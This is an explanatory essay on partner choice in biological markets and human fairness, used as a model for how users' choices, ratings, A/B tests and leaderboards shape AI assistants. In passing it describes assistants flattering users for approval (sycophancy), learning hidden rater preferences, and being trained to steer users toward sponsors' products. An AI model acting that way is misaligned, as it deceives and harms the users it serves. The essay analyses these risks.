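# Partner choice and biological markets as a model for users selecting among AI assistants

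## Biological markets, and how users' choices reach an AI model

Partner choice is the influence individuals have on one another's conduct by choosing whom to deal with and leaving those who treat them badly. Biologists use it to explain cooperation between unrelated animals, and some theorists of human evolution use it to explain fairness, arguing that people who took too large a share ran short of partners. AI assistants, the conversational products that companies build on large language models, now face something similar. Users choose among them, rate their answers, stop using them, and take part, often without knowing, in trials of their next versions. If humans became fair partly because they had to be chosen as partners, does having to be chosen by users make AI assistants fair too?

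Partner choice differs from partner control, which means influencing a given partner's conduct by rewarding or punishing it within the relationship. A diner exercises control by sending a dish back and choice by eating elsewhere next week. The threat to leave works only if an individual has a decent outside option, meaning it can expect to do at least as well with another partner. A biological market is a setting in which organisms exchange goods or services and can choose among competing partners. Finding and assessing a new partner takes time and energy, and Noë (2016), in *How do biological markets compare to the markets of economics?*, points out that when this prevents both sides from switching, partner control takes over.

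### From two players to a market

For years the standard model of cooperation between non-relatives was the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. The same two players meet repeatedly, and either can gain in each round by cheating the other, but the prospect of retaliation can deter cheating and make cooperation more beneficial in the long run. The model doesn't explain how players choose partners, because chance or some outside mechanism forms the pairs. Noë and Hammerstein (1994), in *Biological Markets*, focused on how pairs form. In their models an animal compares the offers of several potential partners, and those partners compete by improving what they offer.

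They showed the difference with two invented species. A snake, the "boa constructor", lays her eggs in an open desert nest, where they overheat. A "shadowbird" that nests with her can shade them with its tail, and its own eggs cannot survive without her protection. Two of the boa's eggs survive if she is alone, four if she has a short-tailed bird and six if she has a long-tailed one. A breeding bird would lay six eggs if its tail were no burden, but a short tail reduces this by the equivalent of one egg and a long tail by three.

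With one boa and one bird, the bird grows its tail first and the boa then accepts or rejects the bird. She does better to accept it whether its tail is long or short, because even with a short-tailed bird she has four eggs, compared with two if she rejects it. A long tail therefore gains the bird nothing, and selection favours a short one, which leaves the bird with five eggs and the boa with four.

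Suppose two birds apply for the one nest. If both have short tails, each has an even chance of the place and expects 6/2 − 1 = 2. If only one has a long tail, it is certain to get the place and receives 6 − 3 = 3, while its rival is left with −1. If both have long tails, each expects 6/2 − 3 = 0, which is still better than the −1 of being the only short-tailed applicant. A long tail is therefore the better choice whatever the rival has. Both birds end up with long tails and an expected payoff of 0, instead of the 2 they would expect with short tails, while the boa's brood rises from four to six. The boa gets this result without punishing anyone or keeping a record of past dealings. When individuals outbid their rivals in this way by giving more help in order to be chosen as partners, biologists call it competitive altruism.

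With many traders on each side, competition alone does not guarantee good offers. In Noë and Hammerstein's model, one class of traders chooses partners and the other, the sellers, decides between low and high effort. If choosers can easily compare a few offers, low effort remains stable until sellers outnumber choosers by a ratio of roughly (x − c₁)/(x − c₂), where x is what a deal is worth to the seller, and c₁ and c₂ are what the seller gives up by making low and high effort. The shadowbird's figures give a ratio of 5/3. Below the ratio, extra effort is wasted because nearly every seller finds a partner anyway. Above it, only high effort survives. Female scorpionflies, who can judge a male's gift of prey on the spot, behave much as the model predicts. They reject small prey when many males are offering and accept any prey when few are.

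If, however, a chooser meets sellers one at a time and loses a lot by moving on, it is stable for choosers to accept any offer and for sellers to offer little, at almost any ratio of sellers to choosers. A high-quality market can also exist if there are at least as many sellers as choosers and the loss from moving on is smaller than the difference in value between a good offer and a poor one, but the population won't necessarily reach it. Quality may therefore stay low even with many competing sellers if choosers lose a lot by comparing them.

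The model also leaves out cheating. Noë and Hammerstein assumed that a trader cannot change its offer after the deal, as when a plant has already grown food for the ants that guard it. They suggested that later models treat markets and cheating together. The simple version does not fit an assistant whose quality varies from one answer to the next, or the best-studied animal market.

### The cleaner wrasse and its clients

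The bluestreak cleaner wrasse, *Labroides dimidiatus*, holds a small territory on a coral reef, called a cleaning station, where other fish, its clients, come to have it eat their parasites. A cleaner can have more than 2,000 interactions with clients in a day and, by the figures Noë gives, may cut the density of parasites on them by a factor of four to five.

Cleaners and clients have conflicting interests because cleaners would rather eat the mucus that protects the client's skin than the parasites on it. Triki, Li Richter and colleagues (2025), in *The interplay between satiation and temptation drives cleaner fish Labroides dimidiatus foraging*, treat mucus-eating as cheating and use the client's jolts, abrupt whole-body movements when the cleaner's mouth touches it, as its visible sign. Observers can count jolts, but a jolt is only a correlate of cheating. Cleaners feed indiscriminately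 on anaesthetised clients, which suggests that their usual restraint depends on what an alert client can do. Most clients are not predators and cannot cheat a cleaner in return, but they can chase it or leave.

Only some clients can leave for another cleaning station. Resident clients have small home ranges that contain a single station. Other species range over several stations or come in from open water, and these visitors can return to the cleaners that serve them well. Noë reports that when a resident and a visitor arrive together, the cleaner always serves the visitor first. Visitors also get longer inspections and fewer bites than residents of the same size. The comparison has to control for size because visitors tend to be bigger and bigger fish carry more parasites, so a cleaner might prefer them for the extra food.

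Bshary and Grutter (2002), in *Experimental evidence that partner choice is a driving force*, removed the difference in meals. They gave twelve wild-caught cleaners two plexiglas plates carrying equal amounts of prawn. One plate represented a visitor, and the experimenters removed it if the cleaner did not feed there first. The other represented a resident and stayed available. In the first session of five trials the cleaners showed no clear preference, but by the second, ten of the twelve mostly went to the visitor plate first. The next day the plates swapped roles, and after one more confused session eleven of the twelve had switched. The fish did not need to understand markets to do this. Bshary and Grutter noted that a rule as simple as not starting with the plate they had finished on last time would be enough.

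Evidence that competition among cleaners improves their service is mixed. In *Competition encourages cooperation*, Adam (2010) observed a single client species, the ornate butterflyfish, on a reef in French Polynesia. These fish defend fixed territories in pairs. Of the pairs that had any bluestreak cleaners in their territory, eleven had one cleaning station and thirteen had two or more. Adam matched fish by size to control for parasite load, which left seven with one station and eight with several. Cleaners inspected clients that had several stations for longer at a time and broke off fewer interactions with them, but there was no detectable difference in how often they cheated. The median across all the fish was 0.28 cheating events per minute of cleaning.

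The samples are too small to rule out a modest fall in biting. Still, the butterflyfish did not seem to rely on competition between cleaners to prevent cheating. Thirteen of the 24 chased a cleaner at least once, fish with other stations available did so about as often as fish without, and only four were seen to jolt and swim off without a chase. Cheated fish were not significantly less likely to return to the same station next time, though only six fish supplied data for that test. Having a choice of stations brought these clients attention from cleaners, but they still punished bites themselves. Partner control also works between cleaners. They often serve clients in male–female pairs, and males may chase a female that cheats, which is one reason joint inspections are usually better than solitary ones, according to *The Neurobiology of Mutualistic Behavior*.

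Clients learn about cleaners from other clients' visits as well as from their own. In *Image scoring and cooperation in a cleaner fish mutualism*, Bshary and Grutter (2006) let each client watch two cleaners through one-way mirrors. One cleaner fed off a model fish, while the other swam near a model without touching it. In two successive years, with fourteen clients each year, the clients spent significantly more than half their time beside the cleaner that was feeding. Neither cleaner was seen to cheat, so the experiment shows that clients prefer a cleaner they have seen give good service to one they have no information about.

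A second experiment tested whether an audience changes the cleaner's behaviour. Plates carried fish flakes, which stood for parasites, and prawn, which stood for mucus and which cleaners prefer. Eating prawn made a plate disappear. For twelve cleaners, it also made a second, waiting plate disappear, as a bystander would leave after seeing a bite. For twelve others, the second plate stayed. The first group ate only flakes from the first plate in a median of 7 trials out of 20, compared with 1.5 for the second group. The audience made a difference, but the typical cleaner in the first group still ate prawn from the first plate, and so lost the second, in most trials.

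Cleaners don't always follow supply and demand either. If they become scarce, each client has fewer alternatives and cheating should rise, yet Triki and colleagues describe an earlier field experiment in which removing half the cleaners left the clients' jolt rates unchanged. Their explanation is that clients that get cleaned less often probably carry more parasites, so the remaining cleaners probably eat better, and a full cleaner has less to gain from mucus. In their field data, resident clients of 17 species jolted less when the cleaner had just served a run of visitors. In three laboratory experiments with real clients, recently fed cleaners also provoked fewer jolts. Experiments with plates gave mixed results, and full cleaners cheated more than hungry ones when the permitted food was especially unattractive. How well a cleaner treats its clients therefore depends on how tempting cheating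 is as well as on how many rivals the cleaner has.

### Four routes from a choice to a model

A cleaner that loses a client loses a meal and can learn from it directly. When a user abandons an assistant, the company bears the loss and decides what to change. Its developers can use further training to adjust the model's parameters, the very large set of numbers that determine how probable each possible continuation of a text is. They can also replace the model with another version or rewrite the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. Users' choices influence these decisions through four main channels.

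The most obvious route is choosing or leaving a product. The chooser may be the user or an employer buying for a whole staff, and they compare whole products, including price, speed and the quality of the app and its answers. This is partner choice in the full biological sense, but it is slow and coarse. A cancelled subscription shows up in revenue within weeks, but the company can't tell from it which answer caused the cancellation, so someone has to guess the reason before anything in the model changes. A product line survives if it earns enough to pay for its successors, usually over months or years.

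Developers can use preference ratings in training. These are judgements of individual answers, such as a thumbs-up from a user or a choice between two answers by a user or a paid rater. The best-known way of using them, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has two stages.

In the first stage, developers collect many pairs of answers to the same prompt, each marked with the one that the rater preferred. They then train a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a score. In the usual formula, if answers A and B have scores *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

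1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

If two options have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the chance to about 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

In the second stage, the assistant's model writes answers to a large number of prompts, and the reward model scores them. An algorithm repeatedly makes small adjustments to the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable and low-scoring ones less. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model keeps it from producing odd text that happens to score well. Some newer methods skip the reward model and adjust the parameters directly from the marked pairs. Both methods use ratings in place of a full definition of a good answer, and the model can learn any pattern in those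 ratings, including preferences the raters did not know they had.

A user's rating of an answer affects the model only after developers use it in training, which may be weeks or months later. The change then reaches everyone who uses the new version, including people who would have rated the answer differently. In biological terms, rating is closer to partner control than to partner choice, because the user rewards or punishes an answer but keeps using the same assistant.

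Companies also run A/B tests, in which they give randomly chosen groups of users different versions of a product and compare the groups' behaviour. The company learns only about the behaviour it chooses to measure, such as how many people return the next day, how long they stay, how often they click the thumbs-up or whether they subscribe. Each user normally sees only one version, so the company makes the comparison and keeps the version with the better figures. A test can be over in days or weeks, and it can detect differences that no individual user could notice. If half of all users return the next day and each group has 100,000 people, chance alone typically produces a difference of about 0.2 percentage points between the groups, so a real difference of half a point will often stand out. In Noë and Hammerstein's model, the time and effort of searching protect poor sellers, but this protection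 hardly arises here because users do no searching.

Public leaderboards come closest to the easy comparison of offers in that model. On the best-known one, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models side by side and votes for one. The site turns the votes into a ranking with a formula of the same family as the one above. A new model can gather enough votes to be ranked in days or weeks. However, the voter does not go on to use the winning model. The ranking matters because other people use it. Customers and journalists consult it, much as bystander fish watch a cleaner at work, and developers may use such scores to decide which of several candidate models to release.

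### Real helpfulness and appeal

All four channels register an assistant's appeal, which is whatever makes users pick it, rate it highly or return to it, whether or not it helps them. Real helpfulness is how well an assistant serves the user's aims, as the user would judge with full information and over time. The two often coincide. For example, a correct answer about train times is both useful and pleasing. But they can differ when a user asks for an opinion on a plan for a business that would run out of cash in its seventh month. Praising the plan may earn a thumbs-up today, but a year later the user would prefer an answer that had pointed out the shortfall. Such praise would be sycophancy, which means agreeing with, validating or flattering a user when the facts or the user's interests do not warrant it.

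In biological markets, too, partners often have to choose by signals before they can sample the goods. Petals advertise nectar, and Noë warns that such advertisements may be exaggerated or entirely dishonest. Partner choice can sometimes correct this. Certain butterfly caterpillars feed ants a sugary fluid in return for protection, and Noë and Hammerstein suggest that the relationship probably began with chemical signals that only appeased or manipulated the ants. Caterpillars in close contact with ants then probably had to replace the dishonest signal with real food.

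An ant can tell food from a signal once it starts to eat. Users can similarly test an assistant's code by running it, but if they ask whether a contract protects them and no dispute ever tests it, they cannot tell whether the answer was right. Economists would call the accuracy of that answer a credence quality, one that the buyer cannot check even after using the product.

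## How partner choice may have made humans fair

When Efe foragers in the Ituri Forest of central Africa hunt in a group, the hunter who shoots the first arrow gets an average of 36% of the meat. The owner of the dog that chased the prey gets 21%, and the hunter who shoots the second arrow gets 9%. Baumard, André and Sperber (2013), in *A mutualistic approach to morality*, cite this as one of many cases in which people divide what they produce together according to what each contributed. They argue that people do this because human ancestors had to compete for places in hunts and other joint ventures, which favoured those who shared impartially.

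Two people may both gain by hunting together, but each would like the larger share. If neither has anyone else to hunt with, the stronger partner can set the terms, because the weaker one will accept almost any share over none. Partner control doesn't prevent this, because the threat to stop cooperating can sustain an unequal split as easily as an equal one.

If both can look for other partners, anyone who offers less than the going share ends up alone, because others do better elsewhere. Someone who offers more keeps her partners, but they exploit her, and she would do better with someone less demanding. Only an impartial split gives neither side a reason to leave. The partners don't have to be equally strong, but they need equally good opportunities outside the partnership, so that each can refuse a share worse than others would give.

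By the same reasoning, shares are unequal when contributions differ. If one role in a hunt takes three units of effort and the other takes one, the person in the demanding role must receive three times as much, or she would be better off taking the easy role in three other hunts. Talent also raises a person's share, because a talented hunter has better outside options. Every hunt she joins has at least one talented member, while less able hunters often end up in hunts with none.

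### A small bargaining model

A highly simplified model illustrates the argument. Two people can share one unit of food if they agree on a split. One of them, picked at random, is the proposer, who names the split, and the other is the responder, who accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both look for new partners, and roles are again assigned at random at the next meeting. Because searching takes time, food gained one meeting later is worth only a fraction *d* of the same food gained now. If partners are easy to find, *d* is close to 1.

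Before chance assigns the roles, each person can expect half a unit, since the two shares add up to 1 and each person is equally likely to get either. Refusing is therefore worth *d*/2 to the responder. She should accept any offer of at least that much, and the proposer has no reason to offer more. At *d* = 0.9 she gets 0.45, and at *d* = 0.5 she gets 0.25. The less people lose by changing partners, the closer the split comes to equality, even though the proposer makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and so holds all the power within the meeting.

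That result depends on the responder's chance of being the proposer next time. Suppose she will always be a responder, she meets one proposer at a time, and the going offer is 0.45. If she refuses, she can expect 0.45 from the next proposer, but the delay makes that worth only 0.405 to her now when *d* is 0.9. She will therefore accept 0.405 today. Proposers know this, so the going offer falls to 0.405, then to about 0.36, and so on towards zero, even though she can change partners as often as she likes. If her chance of proposing at any meeting is instead *q*, and her partners' chance is 1 − *q*, the least she will accept is *dq*. With one chance in ten of proposing, that is only 0.09.

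The outcome reverses if roles stay fixed but the responder can compare several offers at once. Suppose two proposers each have a euro to split and know that the responder will take the better offer. If one offers 50 cents, the other gains by offering 51, and the first then gains by offering 52. The bidding stops a cent or two short of the whole euro, because a proposer who loses can expect nothing better from the next contest. As with the two shadowbirds competing for one nest, the competing side gives away nearly everything it could have gained.

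André and Baumard's *Social opportunities and the evolution of fairness* (2011) uses the version with changing roles. The psychologist Peter DeScioli describes the model in a commentary published with the article by Baumard and colleagues. Simulated agents played a bargaining game in which a responder who refused an offer met a new partner and had a 50% chance of being the proposer. Offers approached an even split as the cost of switching partners approached zero.

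*On the evolutionary origins of equity* (Debove, Baumard and André, 2017) extended this to partners who contribute different amounts. Each generation in its simulations had 500 individuals, each randomly assigned at birth to produce one or two units of resources per unit of time when cooperating. When two met, one was randomly chosen to propose a division, and the other could accept the offered share or go back to searching. Individuals who gathered more resources left more offspring, who inherited their offers and demands with occasional mutations. The first generation offered nothing and accepted any offer.

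When new partners were quick to find and partnerships lasted a long time, low producers evolved to give high producers 66% of what the pair made. High producers gave low producers 33%, and equals split evenly. These shares match the contributions. Two high producers together make four units and keep two each, so a low producer has to offer a high producer two of the three units they would make together. When partners were slow to find, offers stayed very low, and low producers kept most of the resources although they had made less than half. Debove and colleagues then let productivity vary between one and two and used small evolving neural networks to set offers and demands. Each individual again came to receive as much as it produced.

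In both studies, chance decides who makes the offer at each meeting. Baumard and colleagues say in their reply to commentators that partner choice secures fairness if each party could play the other's role with someone else. Users and AI assistants can't do this, since a user does not become the assistant in the next conversation and the assistant can't choose its users. The relevant results are therefore those for fixed roles. Users who try one assistant at a time and find switching a nuisance may get little. If users can compare several assistants side by side, competition pushes the assistants towards giving them whatever they are comparing.

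Nothing holds the split near the middle in either case, because the assistant cannot leave a user who demands too much for a more reasonable one. The company can raise its prices or limit use, so the extreme result fits how the model behaves in conversation better than it fits the terms of a subscription. On this reading, partner choice would more readily produce assistants that are eager to please than assistants that are fair.

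### What people do when they can choose partners

The theory also requires that human ancestors had real alternatives to their current partners, and the evidence for that comes from recent foragers. The Hadza of northern Tanzania constantly join and leave camps, and moving is so easy that one party to a dispute often leaves before anyone admits there is one. A Chenchu man in India who has quarrelled with his group can usually join one of two or three others, but perhaps none will keep him for long if he is notorious for antisocial behaviour. These accounts show that partner choice can discipline people in small mobile groups, but they are only indirect evidence of how people lived when human morality evolved.

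Laboratory evidence is more direct, though it concerns people living today. Baumard and colleagues cite eleven studies, including Barclay and Willer's *Partner choice creates competitive altruism in humans* (2007), as evidence that people pick the most cooperative partners and gradually leave out those who contribute less than others. One of these studies, by Sylwester and Roberts (2010), used a public goods game, in which players pay into a common pot that benefits the whole group. The highest contributors went on to obtain the most profitable partnerships.

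These findings show that people benefit from being generous when others are choosing partners. The ultimatum game experiments that DeScioli cites suggest that whether competition leads to equal shares depends on who is competing. The ultimatum game is the bargaining model above without a second meeting, so if the responder refuses, neither player gets anything. Offers go up when proposers compete for a responder and down when responders compete.

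Other experiments use the dictator game, in which one player alone decides how much of a sum to give another, to test whether people's sense of a fair share depends on what each person contributed. Cherry and colleagues (2002) had some dictators first earn the money by taking a quiz, which paid $10 or $40 depending on their answers. Of those who earned $10, 79% gave the other player nothing, as did 70% of those who earned $40. When dictators had not earned the money, 19% of those with $10 and 15% of those with $40 gave nothing. Ruffle (1998) had the recipients earn the money instead. Compared with when a coin toss set the same sums, dictators gave more to recipients who had won a quiz contest and less to those who had lost.

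Baumard and colleagues conclude that dictators are trying to respect what each player is entitled to. This conclusion fits the results, but the philosophers David Kirkby and Wolfram Hinzen and the legal scholar John Mikhail object that it explains little. People can hold very different views about who is entitled to what, and saying that they find it fair to give others their due is close to a truism.

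Experiments by the economists Alexander Cappelen, Bertil Tungodden and their co-workers illustrate the difficulty. Players produced goods that sold at a randomly determined price, then divided the total earnings. All had the same correct information, but some thought it fair to split the money equally, others in proportion to what each had produced, and others in proportion to what each had earned, luck included. Between 20% and 30% consistently held the last view. Baumard and colleagues answer that an artificial game gives players no clear cue about what sort of venture they are in, so some may treat it like a camping trip, where everyone shares, and others like a market. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since almost any division is fair under some interpretation of the game.

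### Bargaining power, markets and generosity

If outside options explain fairness, people should find market prices fair, but DeScioli points out that they often don't. Many think it wrong to raise the price of snow shovels after a snowstorm. He illustrates the problem with three people who find a cave full of treasure that takes two to carry. Annie and Betty could carry out $8 million, Annie and Cathy $6 million, and Betty and Cathy $4 million. If Annie and Cathy work together, von Neumann and Morgenstern's classic solution from game theory gives Annie $5 million and Cathy $1 million. But if Betty and Cathy could carry out $6 million, the same solution would give Cathy $2 million for working with Annie, even though she and Annie would still carry out the same $6 million. It is hard to see why Cathy's fair share of the treasure she carries with Annie should depend on how much she could carry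 with Betty.

Baumard and colleagues reply that a good partner doesn't take every advantage. The shopkeeper could charge more after a storm, and customers could drive a harder bargain after a dry winter, but both do better over the years if each can rely on the other not to. A fair price reflects costs and benefits over the whole relationship, and a reputation for reliable fairness is worth more than an occasional windfall. This argument works for lasting relationships in which the advantage shifts back and forth, but it is much weaker when one side always has the advantage. It also uses reputation to explain much of what the simple model explained by outside options.

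The philosopher Francesco Guala thinks that bargaining power explains more than fairness does. Outside options are one source of power, but so are physical strength, accumulated wealth and membership in a coalition. From about 10,000 BC, settled farming societies with castes and central rulers displaced egalitarian nomads. The new states emerged on fertile land surrounded by arid land, where leaving was difficult, and their religions and moral codes justified enormous inequality. Sharing became less equal when people couldn't leave, which fits the partner-choice theory. But Guala thinks the history also suggests that humans evolved a general capacity to follow norms, whatever their content, and that the content depends partly on who has power.

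Baumard and colleagues counter that a general capacity for norms would not explain why some norms are moral. They also cite evidence that infants react to unequal distributions at twelve months and that three-year-olds give more to a character who has contributed more. Turkana children in northern Kenya share that intuition. If humans have an evolved sense of fairness, we would expect a preference for rewarding contribution to be early and widespread, but this evidence doesn't show that partner choice produced that sense of fairness.

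The anthropologists Daniel Fessler and Colin Holbrook accept the market model but argue that it should be taken further. If the model is right, people should offer more help when places in joint ventures are scarce than when they are plentiful, so moral behaviour should vary with circumstances. They think it does, since people become more helpful when they see others behave well and less helpful when they see selfishness.

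Gilbert Roberts, who proposed the theory of competitive altruism in 1998, makes a related objection. In his version, people first build a reputation by being generous in public and then use it to attract good partners. Since the later partnership can make up for what they gave earlier, generosity can go well beyond an even exchange. He gives the example of charitable donations, which he thinks have more to do with signalling one's qualities than with fairness.

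The authors answer both by distinguishing how much people cooperate from how they divide the proceeds. Their own model concerns the division, but they agree with Roberts that partner choice can increase how much people cooperate. Because people vary, it is worth looking for the most cooperative partners, and this rewards those who do more. Roberts's mechanism requires only that early generosity is rewarded later, not that people exchange roles. It is therefore a closer match than the fairness model for a product that wins subscribers by making a good first impression.

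A partner can also benefit the person who chooses it at other people's expense. Alex Shaw and Joshua Knobe give the example of Jack Abramoff, an American lobbyist who gave legislators money in return for votes. Abramoff and the legislators were excellent partners to one another but unfair to the public. In an experiment, Shaw and Knobe asked 40 adults whether a company should give an extra raise of $1 an hour to one of two employees or to neither. When both had already received the same raise, 90% chose neither. When one had received less, only 10% chose neither. The employees would never know, and wasting the money won nobody a partner, so people seem to prefer equality for reasons beyond being a good partner.

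Baumard and colleagues say this mistakes their theory for one of self-interested reciprocity, when they are explaining a genuine concern for impartiality. But partner choice will favour that concern only if people prefer partners who are fair to everyone over partners who favour them, which the legislators did not.

Concern for the needy raises a similar problem. Felix Warneken, a developmental psychologist, argues that human fairness often sets merit aside to help people who are badly off, including those who can't take part in joint ventures at all. The 2013 article explains a good deal of this help as mutual insurance. Anyone may fall ill or have bad luck, so everyone gains if people help whenever the giver loses less than the receiver gains. Among the Hiwi, foragers in Venezuela, families with dependent children receive the largest shares of game. Mutual insurance explains help for people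 who might one day return it. As Nalini Ramlakhan and Andrew Brook point out in another commentary, it is a weaker explanation for helping someone with a lifelong disability, whom most people still consider entitled to a share.

### Why be moral and not merely seem so?

Partner choice may reward fair behaviour, but it doesn't obviously reward fair motives. A clever egoist could share when it helped her attract partners and cheat when nobody would find out. Even cleaner wrasse give much the same service to all clients that can go elsewhere, and Redouan Bshary and Nichola Raihani, who study them, think the fish simply learn what benefits them.

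Baumard and colleagues suggest that morality evolved in two steps. People first shared fairly out of calculation, and competition between them then favoured those who cared about fairness itself. They illustrate the second step with Bob and Ann, who have both been reliable partners so far. Bob respects other people's interests when it suits his own, while Ann values doing so for its own sake. Ann is less likely to cheat when she has the chance, so anyone who can tell them apart will choose her. The biologist Robert Trivers had similarly argued in 1971 that someone who makes amends out of calculation may cheat when detection looks less likely. Baumard and colleagues also cite the economist Robert Frank's *Passions within Reason* (1988) as a source for this line of thought.

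This requires pretending to be fair to work less well than being fair, and the paper gives three reasons why it might. Working out on every occasion whether cheating is safe takes mental effort. Pretending is also risky, because one misjudgement, such as cheating in the mistaken belief that nobody is watching, can destroy a reputation. And people often detect pretence from small signs.

Suppose that each act of cheating gains a person 1 point, and that being caught loses them partnerships worth 50 points. Cheating is then worthwhile only when the chance of being caught is below 2%. A person who can't distinguish a 1% risk from a 5% risk, and who faces both equally often, loses on average by cheating and would do better never to consider it. But if the lost partnerships are worth only 5 points, cheating is worthwhile whenever the risk is below 20%, and even a poor judge of risk can gain from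 it.

How much a cheat loses when caught therefore matters a great deal, and among humans gossip increases that loss. A cheated partner tells others, so the cheat loses the trust of a whole community instead of losing one partner and starting again with the next.

People also judge each other better when they have known each other a long time. Pradel and colleagues (2008) had 122 students from six secondary-school classes play an anonymous dictator game and then, without warning, asked them to guess what their classmates had given. The students guessed better than chance, and were more accurate about friends and classmates they disliked than about the rest. The more generous students also tended to be friends with one another, as we would expect if generous people choose each other.

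Finally, there must be signs of motive that are hard to fake. Tetlock and colleagues (2000) described a hospital administrator who had to choose between saving a boy's life and saving the hospital $1 million. Participants thought best of him when he quickly chose the boy and worst when he agonised and chose the money. When the choice was between the lives of two boys, they preferred him to take his time, whichever boy he saved. They were using the speed of the decision to judge what he cared about. Speed is informative only if people with bad motives can't easily control it or don't know what others are looking for.

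The economist Herbert Gintis doubts that such signs could stay reliable. He argues that humans would have become good at faking morality if it had brought an evolutionary benefit. He thinks conscience grew out of a general ability to absorb norms, which first helped people with things like hygiene and delaying rewards. Bshary and Raihani add that people behave better when they can gain prestige, which suggests that some of their good conduct is strategic. Baumard and colleagues accept that people often act well for selfish reasons, but point to anonymous experiments in which most participants still respect others' interests even when this leaves them worse off.

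In small groups, where the same people hunted, ate and raised children together, people's ability to detect deception may have kept up with others' ability to deceive. The ethnographer Christoph von Fürer-Haimendorf wrote in 1967 that a Chenchu man either belonged to a close group that knew him in every part of his life or was shut out of almost all social contact. In what he called an advanced society, a person can deal with many people who know him in one limited role and may not care how he behaves outside it.

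## The case that competition for users rewards real helpfulness

The simplest reason to expect competition for users to reward real helpfulness is that companies want their customers to come back. That can lead a company to treat customers honestly even if it knows them only by account number, and it doesn't require the company or its AI model to care about anyone.

### Repeat custom

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when the prospect of future sales makes a firm keep promises that no court will enforce. They assumed that managers care only about maximising the firm's wealth and place no value on honesty. Buyers in their model can't tell whether a product is as good as the seller claims until they use it. A firm can therefore sell a low-quality product at a high-quality price once. The buyers then tell one another, and from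 the next period nobody pays the firm a high-quality price again. The firm keeps its promises if the future profits it would lose are worth more than the gain from cheating.

In this model, cheating always comes to light. If buyers detect it only some of the time, the firm faces the same trade-off as a person tempted to cheat a partner, and stays honest when

gain from cheating ≤ chance of detection × future profit lost.

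Suppose an honest firm earns a profit of 10 per period and values profit one period later at 0.9 of the same profit now. Its future profits are worth 9 + 8.1 + 7.29 and so on, which adds up to 90. If cheating would gain it 20 and buyers have a 50% chance of noticing, the expected loss is 45 and cheating doesn't pay. If the chance is 5%, the expected loss is 4.5 and cheating pays. Cheating breaks even when the chance is about 22%, and this threshold is the same for a firm that plans to cheat in every period until someone notices.

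An AI company might cheat by quietly replacing a good model with a cheaper one, or by training its assistant to recommend products whose makers pay the company. The company's desire to keep its users protects them better against bad code, which they soon notice, than against slightly biased advice about insurance.

It also requires the firm to have something to lose. Under perfect competition, the price of a high-quality product just covers the cost of making it, so an honest firm has no profit to lose. Klein and Leffler show that such a firm will always cheat. Buyers foresee this and pay only for the minimum quality they can check in advance, so nobody supplies the better product, even if buyers would willingly pay for it. A high enough price above cost solves this problem. At a real interest rate of 5%, such a price exists as long as a cheating firm would not expand its output by more than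 twenty times what it would produce honestly.

The harder cheating is to detect, the more future profit a firm must have at stake to stay honest. With a 5% chance of detection, the firm in the example would need future profits worth 400, or about 44 per period instead of 10, to outweigh a gain of 20 from cheating. A price war between AI companies could therefore weaken their reasons to be honest. But a company that is losing money today may still have a lot at stake if it expects to earn large profits later.

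Buyers may struggle to judge whether a firm has enough at stake. *Can High Prices Ensure Product Quality*, a later response to Klein and Leffler, points out that their model assumes buyers know firms' costs. Buyers who don't know them can't tell whether a high price reflects a healthy profit or just high costs. In the later model, firms that can make good products cheaply spend conspicuously to show that they earn a good margin. Klein and Leffler had already argued that advertising can indicate that a firm will probably keep its promises, because the investment loses its value if customers leave.

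Their model also assumes that buyers share information perfectly. They note that cheating becomes more tempting if buyers communicate poorly or forget, or if newcomers who know nothing of the firm's past keep arriving. AI assistants have many such newcomers. But a large firm has less to gain from cheating, because a buyer's friends and family are more likely to be its customers too and to pass on what they find. This supports the argument if a few assistants serve most users.

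### A market of biased assistants

A company could also design its assistant from the start to steer users towards whatever suits the company. Better technical control over AI doesn't remove this motive. *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (Byrnes, 2023) reports that Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose put the risk of human extinction from AI at only 1% in their essay, though Byrnes is much more pessimistic. Even if AI is easy to control, a company can make its model serve the company as easily as the user, so anyone making the market argument has to explain why the company would choose the user.

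In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) argue mathematically that a user who can choose among several biased assistants may do almost as well as she would with one perfectly aligned assistant, meaning one whose goals exactly match hers.

In their model, the user must choose an action whose value to her depends on facts she doesn't fully know. The assistants know something about those facts. Each provider has its own preferences about what she does, and it first commits to a conversation rule chosen to serve them. The rule determines how its assistant will respond at any point in any conversation. In practice, the provider commits by training and releasing a model. The user knows these rules, decides how to question the assistants and then acts. Collina and colleagues study the equilibria of this game, in which no provider could do better by changing only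 its own rule. Like Noë and Hammerstein's traders, the providers can't change their offers after the deal, so the model leaves out the kind of cheating that Klein and Leffler studied.

The central condition concerns the providers as a group. Let *u*(*a*, *y*) be the value to the user of taking action *a* when the facts are *y*, and let *U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) be its value to provider *i*. There must be weights *w*₁ to *w*ₖ, none of them negative and together adding up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that for every action and every possible state of the facts

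|*w*₁*U*₁(*a*, *y*) + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ ε.

Some weighted average of the providers' preferences, shifted up or down by a constant, must match the user's preferences to within a small error ε. No single provider has to share her preferences, and nobody has to know the weights, as long as they exist.

Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose medical assistants come from rival drug companies. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are two equally common kinds of patient and two drugs, A and B. The right drug cures 50% of patients and the wrong one 40%, and only the assistants can tell which kind a patient is. Each drug's maker offers an assistant that values a cure as much as the doctor does, but adds a bonus of 0.2 whenever she prescribes its maker's drug. For a patient who needs drug B, the values are as follows.

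| | Doctor prescribes A | Doctor prescribes B |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the doctor (chance of a cure) | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Value to the maker of A | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Value to the maker of B | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Average of the two makers, minus 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The maker of A would prefer that this patient get the wrong drug. But the two bonuses offset each other, so the average of the makers' values, minus a constant, equals the doctor's. The same is true for patients who need A, so the condition holds with ε = 0.

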